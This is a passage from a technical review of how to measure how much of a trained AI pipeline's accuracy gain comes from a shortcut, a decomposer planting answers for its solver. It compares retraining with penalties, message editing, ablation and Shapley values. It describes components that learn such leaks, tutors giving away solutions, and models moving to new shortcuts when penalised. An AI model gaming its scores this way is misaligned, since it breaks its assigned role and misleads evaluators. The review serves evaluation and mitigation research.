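| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 60% |
| Hard, λ = 1.0 | 12.6 | 5.3% | 95% |

The tutors in the last two rows leak equally often, but one keeps 60% of the gain and the other keeps 95%. The hard penalty must have removed something besides leaks, perhaps because the tutor learns nothing about helping the student from a rejected dialogue. The tutor trained with λ = 0.5 leaked slightly less often than the untrained one and still kept 79% of the gain. The share reported by an evaluator who tried only one of these penalties would depend heavily on which one they chose.

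### Two training runs don't show what one pipeline relies on

Retraining compares two training procedures, while the attribution question concerns a single trained pipeline. Both calculations start from the same two scores, B before training and T after ordinary training. The third score is C after penalised training in one case, and R, the trained pipeline's score with planted answers removed from its messages, in the other:

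- Share by retraining = (T − C) ÷ (T − B)
- Share by attribution = (T − R) ÷ (T − B)

The shares are equal only if C equals R. For the decomposer pipeline, B is 0.240, T is 0.550 and C is 0.297, but Cao and colleagues didn't measure R. If R were 0.40, the leaks would account for 48% of the gain. If R were 0.20, they would account for 113%, because the trained pipeline would do worse without its leaks than the untrained pipeline did.

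The same problem arises in statistics when measuring how important a variable is to a prediction. A common method is to fit a model with the variable and another without it, then compare their errors. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this "algorithm reliance" and point out that it involves two models, so it can't measure how much either one relies on the variable. Their own measure, "model reliance", keeps one model, scrambles the variable's values, and divides the new error by the original error.

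For example, a weather model might have readings from two thermometers that always agree, and use only one of them. Scrambling that thermometer's readings would ruin the forecasts, but refitting the model without them would leave the forecasts unchanged, because the new model would use the other thermometer. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which removes inputs from images and retrains, carries the same caveats. The retrained model isn't the one under study, and another input may hold the same information.

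C and R can differ for several reasons in a pipeline.

**Penalised training may produce a new strategy.** This raises C. The new strategy could be better splitting, as Cao and colleagues suggest for their strongest penalty, or another shortcut. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), which trains reasoning models to respond safely, suppressed the models' reliance on particular words and found that they temporarily relied more on formatting, until a further part of the method reduced that too. Similarly, a decomposer penalised for writing "Nepal" might describe the country's flag instead. The leak count would miss this, so even the gain that survives a penalty isn't necessarily legitimate.

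**The penalty may suppress legitimate learning.** If it does, C falls and the shortcut looks more important than it was. The results from the hard tutor penalty suggest that this effect can be large.

**The solver may have adapted to leaks.** This would lower R, because a solver with little practice at answering proper sub-questions does worse when the planted answers are removed.

To measure R directly, the evaluator would redact the sub-questions that the unpenalised decomposer wrote for the same 200 test questions, then rerun the solver. They would do this for all three seeds and include the usual sham edits. This needs no further training of the decomposer pipeline, which took over four hours per run on a high-end graphics processor. The evaluator should also redact the messages of the untrained and penalised pipelines, since both sets contain some planted answers.

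If R were near 0.30, the two methods would agree, and Cao and colleagues' conclusion would be much stronger. A much higher R would suggest that the penalty had suppressed legitimate learning. If R were much lower, the evaluator could give the redacted messages to the untrained solver. If that solver scored better, it would suggest adaptation.

Versions of the pipeline saved during training offer another check. Leaking surged only after the fourth epoch, but Cao and colleagues describe accuracy as improving steadily. Any accuracy gained before the surge is unlikely to have come from more frequent leaks.

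Retraining still has advantages. The components are trained under the penalty, so the solver never receives an edited message unlike those it trained on. Retraining also measures the accuracy a developer can expect from training with the penalty. For that purpose, 0.297 is the relevant number, whatever the value of R.

### Did the penalty only slow learning down?

Cao and colleagues anticipate the objection that their penalty simply makes training less effective. They answer it by looking at how the trained weights changed from one epoch to the next.

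The first measurement is the cosine similarity between consecutive updates, which is 1 if two updates point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Without the penalty, the similarity in the decomposer rose from 0.23 to 0.55 around the time leaking surged, then fell again. It averaged 0.36 without the penalty and 0.07 with it. In the retrieval pipeline, the penalty reduced the similarity only from 0.32 to 0.20.

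They then defined a "drift direction" as the average unpenalised update during the epochs when the shortcut was growing fastest, and measured how closely every update aligned with it:

| Pipeline | Alignment without penalty | Alignment with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Retrieval | +0.22 | +0.006 |

They conclude that the penalty steers training away from the shortcut instead of suppressing learning in general.

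These measurements are inconclusive because the drift direction is an average of the unpenalised updates, so those updates are bound to align with it to some extent. Five updates of equal length in unrelated directions have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with their own average. If five more updates had zero similarity to that average, the mean over all ten epochs would be 0.22. This matches the figure for the retrieval pipeline, where the drift direction comes from five epochs. The decomposer's 0.50 is harder to explain this way.

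Random updates would also produce the near-zero alignment seen with the penalty, since two random directions among millions of weights are almost always close to perpendicular. Cao and colleagues describe the penalised decomposer's consecutive updates as nearly indistinguishable from random vectors. They infer that little legitimate learning was available, but a penalty that prevented legitimate learning could produce the same pattern. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the length of the updates, so the penalty may have made them smaller.

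The drift direction can also include legitimate gains. If the decomposer learned to split questions better in the same epochs as it learned to leak, the average update contains both changes, and steering away from it would remove both.

Consistent updates also don't seem to be a general sign of a shortcut. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found that the main directions of change were less consistent in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. That study used a different measure of similarity on different tasks, so it doesn't refute the decomposer result.

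The accuracy results are better evidence that the penalty doesn't always suppress learning, because the retrieval pipeline apparently improved under a light penalty. But λ was fifty times as large in the main decomposer experiment. A direct test would apply the same penalty where leaking is nearly impossible, for example by giving the passages to the solver but not the decomposer. If penalised and ordinary training then produced equal gains, there would be little reason to worry that the penalty suppresses learning.

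### Rewarding only the permitted paths

Training can stop rewarding a shortcut instead of penalising it, as in the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues. They call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to write a suitable reward for it and deliberate influence on it could do harm. One reason they give for protecting a variable is that the designer has given components separate roles, much as judges are supposed to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

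The objective for an action *a* is

U(a, Z(d))

where U is the reward, Z is the protected variable and Z(d) is its value under a default action *d*. For the decomposer, with planted answers as the protected variable, this is the mixed score Y(1, 0) from the four-score method.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but it is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the person's position is protected, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then earns nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

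The method depends on several assumptions:

- **The protected variable is separate.** Somebody has to draw the causal graph and decide what counts as delicate. Planted answers share a message with legitimate sub-questions, so training would need a redactor at every step, and the decomposer could learn to write leaks that the redactor misses.
- **There is a sensible default.** The designer can simulate a trusted policy, assume that the variable changes in its usual way, or hold it at its starting value. The default must not depend on the agent's current action, or the incentive returns.
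- **The mixed outcome is computable.** It usually is for a pipeline that the evaluator can rerun, apart from the recanting-witness problem inside a single message.
- **Side effects are harmless.** Accidental influence on the protected variable must do no damage, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

The last assumption failed in their own simulation of a system that recommends articles. Protecting users' preferences slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy. But users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

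A decomposer trained this way might also keep leaking, as the tutor of Macina and colleagues did when training neither rewarded nor penalised leaks. Even a tutor trained with a rule against giving away solutions gave them away in 31% of dialogues, about half the rate without the rule. This result comes from one small model and one seed, but it means an evaluator has to score the retrained pipeline with planted answers removed. Otherwise, any leaks will reach the solver again and raise the score.

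Blocking too much of a model's influence can prevent it from learning at all. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives in two simple games between a sender and a receiver. In the first, the sender is an army that can pretend to be strong when it is weak by defending its position. Removing its influence over the receiver made the sender act honestly. In the second, the receiver bets on a number that only the sender can see. The sender earns rewards only through the receiver's bet, so removing its influence left it nothing to learn.

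A decomposer is in the same position as the second sender, because it affects the answer only through its message. The objective therefore has to protect the planted answers and leave the rest of the message alone. Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a "shield", which accepts a new policy only after checking that it isn't deceptive. In both games this produced the best honest policy. However, they checked every possible situation, and a pipeline evaluator could check only a sample of questions.

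*MONA* (2025) limits optimisation differently, by giving each action its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. Later results don't feed back into the reward. Applied to the decomposer, the overseer would rate the sub-questions before the solver answers them, and the final score would not count towards the decomposer's reward. Planting an answer would then increase the decomposer's reward only if the overseer approved of it. The shortcut would return if the overseer judged sub-questions by how easily the solver could answer them.

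## Ablation accounting and how it compares with mediation

Ablation is the easiest way to divide up a gain because it requires no edited messages or further training. The evaluator removes a component from the trained pipeline, or restores its old version, and records the change in the score.

### Removing a component or putting back its old version

The simplest calculation, *leave-one-out*, subtracts the pipeline's score after one such change from the complete pipeline's score. In the invented pipeline from the earlier message-swap example, training both components raised accuracy from 20% to 60%. The new decomposer scored 48% with the old solver, and the new solver scored 16% with the old decomposer.

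Putting back the old decomposer loses 44 points, and putting back the old solver loses 12. These losses add up to 56 points, although training gained only 40. The extra 16 points are the interaction, which exists only when both components are new. Reverting either one removes it, so leave-one-out ablation counts it twice.

Removing a component gives a different number, because it also takes away whatever the component contributed before training. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of removing an agent from a team of AI agents, replacing its underlying model, and improving its prompt. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, in teams where an orchestrator assigns the work, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents, because a team can stop working without its orchestrator. Changing models or prompts spread the credit more evenly.

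When Lu and colleagues improved the prompt of just one agent, the average success rate was 44.2% if they picked the agent by a removal-based ranking and 48.0% if they picked it by testing the new prompts directly. By the same logic, an evaluator who wants to know what training contributed should undo the training and leave the component in place.

Asking a language model to predict the effect of a removal takes less compute than running the reduced team, but on the planning benchmark its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases. Most of these errors were predictions of success where the team failed.

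### Running every combination

The four scores above form a version grid, which has a cell for every combination of old and new components. A grid for *n* components has 2<sup>n</sup> cells. The same design works for components that are either on or off.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five additions to a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 HotpotQA questions. Four of the additions were instructions to plan, reason in steps, keep a memory and reflect, and the fifth was access to tools. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct ones. The bare model scored 0.047 and the full agent 0.210. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the 32 scores, and the last gives Liu's Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over every order of adding the components:

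| Component | Rise when added to the bare model | Loss when removed from the full agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.237 | 0.183 | 0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Reflection | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Memory | 0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |

With a single random seed, memory helped the bare model but seemed to hurt the full agent, which scored 0.254 without it. Over ten seeds, the full agent averaged 0.177 with memory and 0.170 without it, so the apparent harm disappeared. Grids need repeated runs, especially when evaluators interpret differences between neighbouring cells.

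Some of the 0.177 credited to tool use may also reflect knowing how to submit an answer. Liu points out that the tool instructions contained the submission format, so agents without tools didn't have it. Similarly, an evaluator who removes a decomposer should check that the solver can still read its input before attributing the drop in performance to the loss of decomposition.

Liu reports that a model with no interactions, in which each component adds a fixed amount, explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. This is only weak support for leave-one-out, because tool use alone explains about 86%, judging by the same scores. The other four components could interact quite strongly without changing the 91.6% much. For example, in the single-seed results, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools alone, but raised it by 0.094 when planning and reflection were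 also present.

### Factorial designs and shares of variance

Statisticians call such a grid a factorial design. Each component is a factor, and its versions are the factor's levels. A full factorial design includes every combination of levels, and analysis of variance then estimates how much of the variation in the scores is associated with each factor and each interaction.

CAFE, which Lukassen and colleagues built for compound AI systems, automates this process. Users list the alternatives for each component, and the tool runs the combinations, has an AI judge or people rate the answers, and fits a statistical model that accounts for differences in question difficulty. It can also run every combination more than once.

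The test pipeline answered 50 HotpotQA questions with every combination of three kinds of retrieval, three language models and a placebo step that did nothing whether on or off. The 18 combinations produced 900 answers, each rated from 0 to 2. Partial η² measures the size of each effect as the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| Factor | Average rating at each level | Partial η² |
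|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | None 0.75, basic 1.48, with reranking 1.71 | 0.228 |
| Language model | Small 1.08, medium 1.35, large 1.51 | 0.052 |
| Placebo step | Off 1.30, on 1.32 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval × model | | 0.019 |

The tool therefore detected the expected effects and correctly detected none for the placebo. The interaction was small but statistically significant (p = 0.002).

The tool supports repeated runs, but the study ran each combination only once per question. The placebo partly makes up for this, because its two settings amount to two runs of the same pipeline. The average ratings within each pair never differed by more than 0.08, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

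Lukassen and colleagues also shuffled the 900 ratings at random 500 times, and the tool reported a significant effect 4.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But shuffling also breaks the link between answers to the same question, so this doesn't test whether the tool handles that link correctly. The tool's output included a warning that it couldn't estimate the differences between questions reliably, and a recommendation to trust the effect sizes more than the p-values.

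Shares of variance are a poor substitute for shares of a gain. A component produces variance whether it raises or lowers the score, and adding a terrible option for a component to the test makes that component look more important. An evaluator who uses a factorial design to explain a training gain should therefore use the old and new versions of each component as the levels and report the scores instead of shares of variance.

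If a large grid would take too many runs, an evaluator can run a carefully chosen part of it. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of a coding agent with eight combinations instead of 16. The design uses the combinations with an even number of components switched on: none, all four and the six pairs. This keeps each component's own effect separate from every two-way interaction, but it mixes the two-way interactions with each other. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the results whether the first two components work well together or the last two do.

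With only three components, there is little reason not to test every combination. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. The evaluator adds the changes one at a time, records how much each raises the score, and averages over every possible order. In the running example, training changed only the decomposer, and the scores were 0.20 before training, 0.40 with better splitting only, 0.50 with planted answers only and 0.60 with both:

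| | Planted answers add | Better sub-questions add |
|---|---|---|
| Planted answers first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Better sub-questions first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Share of the 0.40 gain | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The general formula for change *i* among *n* changes is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is any group of changes that leaves out *i*, v(S) is the score with only those changes, and |S| is the number of changes in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the changes in S come before *i*.

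Leave-one-out losses usually don't add up to the whole gain, but Shapley values always do because they divide each interaction equally among the changes involved. In the example, the interaction is −0.10, so each change's pure effect falls by 0.05, from 0.30 to 0.25 and from 0.20 to 0.15. Equal division is only a convention. Giving the order in which planted answers come first three times the weight of the other order would raise the planted answers' share of the gain to 69%.

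Each change's share of the credit also depends on how the evaluator lists the changes. In the earlier version of this example, ten of the 100 questions could be fixed by either planted answers or better splitting alone, so each change got credit for five. Suppose the evaluator instead lists better splitting as two changes, clearer wording and a better choice of steps, and either alone would fix those ten questions. The planted answers then get credit for only a third of the ten, although the pipeline is the same.

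Shapley values can also divide the gains in the CAFE study. Going from the small model without retrieval to the large model with reranked retrieval raised the average rating from 0.36 to 1.78. Retrieval added 1.23 with the small model and 0.65 with the large one, so its Shapley value is their average, 0.94. That is 66% of the improvement, and the larger model accounts for the other 34%. Retrieval therefore gets about twice as much credit as the model, compared with more than four times as much under partial η².

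### A benchmark for the parts of an agent

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used Shapley values to compare language models as parts of an agent. Their benchmark, CapaBench, has more than 1,500 tasks and divides the agent into four modules for planning, reasoning about the next step, turning decisions into actions, and reflecting on failures.

By default, the small model Llama3-8B runs all four modules. The benchmark replaces it with the model under test in every combination of modules, which makes 16 configurations. This resembles a version grid more than a removal study, because every configuration has all four modules.

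These are some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with each module's credit in percentage points:

| Task | All default | All Claude | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 |
| Operating-system commands | 1.0% | 60.8% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 |
| Ordering tickets | 19.9% | 62.9% | 0.3 | 18.6 | 21.7 | 2.4 |

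The credits in each row add up to the gain, apart from rounding. They differ widely between tasks. Action gets most of the credit in mathematics, while reasoning gets most of it in operating-system commands. On the algebra problems, replacing only the planner lowered accuracy from 21.6% to 18.4%, but planning still gets positive credit for mathematics as a whole because replacing the planner helped in other combinations.

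A Shapley value depends on the starting point. Yang and colleagues repeated the robot-control tasks with GPT-3.5 as the default model and checked whether each pair of test models kept the same order. The order stayed the same for 92% of pairs on reasoning, 86% on action and 72% on planning, but only 58% on reflection, where chance alone would give 50%. They report an overall consistency of 85%, though these four figures average 77%. This problem is less serious for an evaluator studying a training gain, because the pipeline before training is an obvious starting point.

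### How well does leave-one-out approximate Shapley values?

For ten components, leave-one-out requires 11 configurations and exact Shapley values require 1,024, so several studies have checked whether leave-one-out is good enough.

*Compositional RL* (2026) compared leave-one-out with the Shapley value for a pool of four specialist models, using four datasets and four ways of combining the models' answers. Over 64 comparisons, the two measures had a correlation of 0.66. The paper concludes that leave-one-out tracks the Shapley value, which takes more computation. This is true on average, but a correlation of 0.66 means that leave-one-out accounts for less than half of the variation in the Shapley value. Leave-one-out also gave lower values in nearly every case, as one would expect if the remaining models could often make up for the one removed.

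Lu and colleagues cared more about ranking agents than measuring their exact shares. The two methods' rankings had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on what the team changed about the agents. Leave-one-out used between a twelfth and half as many tokens as the other method. Acting on either ranking led to similar results.

The exception was WorkBench, a set of office tasks, where the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.50. Two agents in the WorkBench team had the same role, and the second added nothing when the first was present. Leave-one-out gave most of the team almost no credit, while the Shapley value also counted what the agents contributed to smaller teams.

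### What one-at-a-time removal misses

Redundancy is the main weakness of leave-one-out. If either of two components can produce the right answer, removing one changes nothing, and both appear worthless. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows the extreme case, in which the evaluator duplicates every agent. Leave-one-out then gives every agent a score of zero, because the removed agent's copy takes over.

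Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked heads in GPT-2 small by their effect when added. The top-ranked head is a milder case, because adding it had an effect of 2.575 but removing it caused a drop of only 0.294.

Removal scores also don't predict the effect of removing several parts at once. Disabling all 144 heads did less damage than disabling only the 26 in the known circuit. This held for 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so a few unusual prompts can't explain it.

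The effect of a single head could also depend on which other heads were working. Disabling one backup head normally lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 0.05, but by 0.31 when the main group of heads was already off. Another head seemed harmful because disabling it raised the preference by 0.36, but with the main group off, disabling it lowered the preference by 0.24. A designer who deleted every part that seemed useless or harmful could therefore make the system much more fragile without seeing any fall in the score.

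In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that changing two parts of GPT-2 small together could have a different effect from the sum of the separate changes. An evaluator can find such effects by disabling groups of parts, but a large network has too many groups to test. The number of possible groups grows exponentially if group size grows with the model, so Yan, Wei and colleagues had to replace the exhaustive search with an approximate one.

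### From attention heads to pipelines

The arithmetic of interactions applies to any system whose parts an evaluator can switch on or off, so a pipeline component can also have a large effect when added and a small one when removed. Results from GPT-2 are weak evidence of how often this happens in pipelines.

Every attention head adds its output to a shared stream that later layers read, so information can always bypass any one head. In the decomposer–solver pipeline, the solver receives only the sub-questions, so information about the original question can reach it only through the decomposer. Redundancy is more likely in a pipeline where several components receive the original question, or where a reader can answer from memory when the retriever fails.

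The choice of replacement also affects how well the rankings by adding and by removing agree. In GPT-2, "removing" a head meant giving it the output it would have produced for a different prompt. The two rankings correlated at 0.509 when that prompt used unrelated names, and at 0.919 when it only swapped the two names. Neither replacement closely resembles putting back the weights from before training.

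Vaidvanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small networks compiled from computer programs. In 99 of them, the interactions were practically zero, because each operation reads only the variables assigned to it. A pipeline whose components exchange a few well-defined fields may behave more like these networks than like GPT-2, though this is a guess. Even such a pipeline will have interactions if two components can do the same job.

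Evidence from pipelines suggests that leave-one-out ablation often gives a reasonable ranking but can fail badly when roles overlap. The CAFE study found that the interaction was much smaller than the main effect of retrieval, while in the WorkBench team, two agents with the same role were enough to make leave-one-out misleading. Pipelines are easier to test exhaustively than neural networks, since a pipeline with five components has only 32 combinations.

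### Credit for a component is not credit for a path

All these methods share a more basic limit, because ablation gives credit to components, but whether a gain is legitimate depends on what passes between them.

In the running example, putting back the old decomposer lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.20. The whole gain disappears because the old decomposer writes neither the new planted answers nor the better sub-questions. A decomposer that had reached 0.60 through better sub-questions alone would give the same result. A full version grid and Shapley values for the components can't tell the two cases apart either, because both methods correctly assign the decomposer 100% of the credit each time.

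The 62.5% share for planted answers came from applying the Shapley formula to two parts of a message. To calculate it, the evaluator first had to edit the messages and get the two intermediate scores. The formula is the same, but the experiment is a message intervention, so it is hard to decide what to remove and what to put in its place.

Component credit can even point to the wrong component. In the earlier example, the decomposer always planted answers, and training only taught the solver to copy them. Restoring the old solver removes the whole gain, while restoring the old decomposer changes nothing. Ablation therefore assigns all the credit to the solver, although the decomposer is the component that breaks its role.

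Some methods give credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, treat each arrow as a channel that carries a value from one variable to the next. They remove an arrow by letting the receiving variable keep using the old value, while other variables may receive the new one. They average the arrow's effect over the permitted orders of updating the graph. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) takes a similar approach and defines a variable's credit as the sum of the credits of its outgoing arrows.

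Both methods explain a model's predictions from its input variables, but an evaluator could use the same idea to measure what each connection in a pipeline contributes. This measurement wouldn't separate planted answers from better sub-questions, because both pass through the same connection.

An evaluator can also ablate components and measure something other than the terminal score. Lu and colleagues did this with a team of AI medical advisers. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement from any replacement. For a decomposer, the evaluator could record the leak rate alongside accuracy. If restoring the old version lowers both, the evaluator knows which component learned to leak, but not how many of the lost points depended on the leaks.

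### What ablation is good for

Ablation needs no causal graph, no definition of a planted answer and no editing of messages. Old components write messages that a real version of the pipeline would have produced, so the solver doesn't receive confusing, half-edited sentences. The trained solver may still handle old messages badly if it has adapted to the trained decomposer, but a developer who put the old decomposer back would see that effect too.

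This makes ablation the natural method for deciding what to ship. A company choosing between the old and new decomposers for a pipeline with the new solver needs to know the 44-point loss in the version grid. Ablation can also show that a component is unnecessary. In the WorkBench tasks, removing one well-chosen agent raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%.

Ablation accounting still assumes that the old and new versions can work together, that the test questions resemble those the pipeline will face, and that every run gets the same clean start as in a message swap.

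Ablation is also a sensible first step in a longer investigation. If restoring a component's old version hardly changes the score, and hardly changes the effects of restoring other components, there is little reason to analyse what training did to its messages. The evaluator can then reserve the more laborious editing for the components that matter.

### When ablation and mediation give the same number

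If the decomposer affects the score only through its messages, restoring the old decomposer is equivalent to giving the new solver the old decomposer's messages. Either experiment lowers the score from 60% to 16% in the version grid, so the leave-one-out loss of 44 points equals the total indirect effect of training through the message. The two can differ if the decomposer also writes to a shared memory, or if restoring its weights changes another component that uses the same model.

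If components do not interact, the gain from adding a new component to the old pipeline equals the loss from removing it from the new one, and both equal its Shapley value. With two components, comparing the sum of the leave-one-out losses with the total gain shows whether they interact. In the version grid, the losses sum to 56 and the gain is 40, so the credit each component gets depends on the method. With three or more components, a matching sum is only weak evidence that there is no interaction, because positive and negative interactions can cancel out.

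Measuring the share of a *shortcut* by ablation requires stricter conditions. Putting back the old decomposer lowers the score by the same amount as removing the trained decomposer's new planted answers only if nothing else the trained decomposer learned affects the score once those answers are gone. An evaluator can test this by removing the new planted answers from the trained decomposer's messages. In the running example, the score then falls to 0.40, while the old decomposer gives 0.20. The 0.20 difference is the value of the better sub-questions without the new planted answers. Ablation would have counted this value and the effect of the planted answers as a single loss.

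Cao and colleagues obtained the 86% figure through constrained retraining, so a version grid or a message intervention could give a different figure. The table compares the methods for a pipeline with *n* components. A run is one pass through the test questions with one configuration, and each configuration usually needs several runs to average out random variation.

| Method | Question answered | Main assumptions | Number of runs | Typical failure |
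|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message intervention | How much of the trained pipeline's gain depends on planted answers? | The evaluator can separate planted answers from legitimate content, and the solver treats edited messages normally | Four configurations to measure both effects and the interaction, plus control edits; no training | The edit misses a disguised answer or damages a good sub-question |
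| Constrained retraining | How much does the pipeline gain if training penalises the shortcut? | The penalty suppresses the shortcut without suppressing legitimate learning | A new training run for each penalty strength and random seed, then a test of each result | The share changes with the penalty, or the pipeline learns another shortcut |
| Component ablation | How much does the score fall without a component, or without its training? | Old and new components can work together, and every run starts from the same state | n + 1 configurations to change each component once | Backup components look unimportant, and leaks disappear together with better sub-questions |
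| Shapley accounting | How much does each component add, averaged over every order? | Every combination can run, and an equal division of interactions is acceptable | 2<sup>n</sup> configurations for exact values | A single share hides the interaction and still doesn't separate legitimate from shortcut gains |
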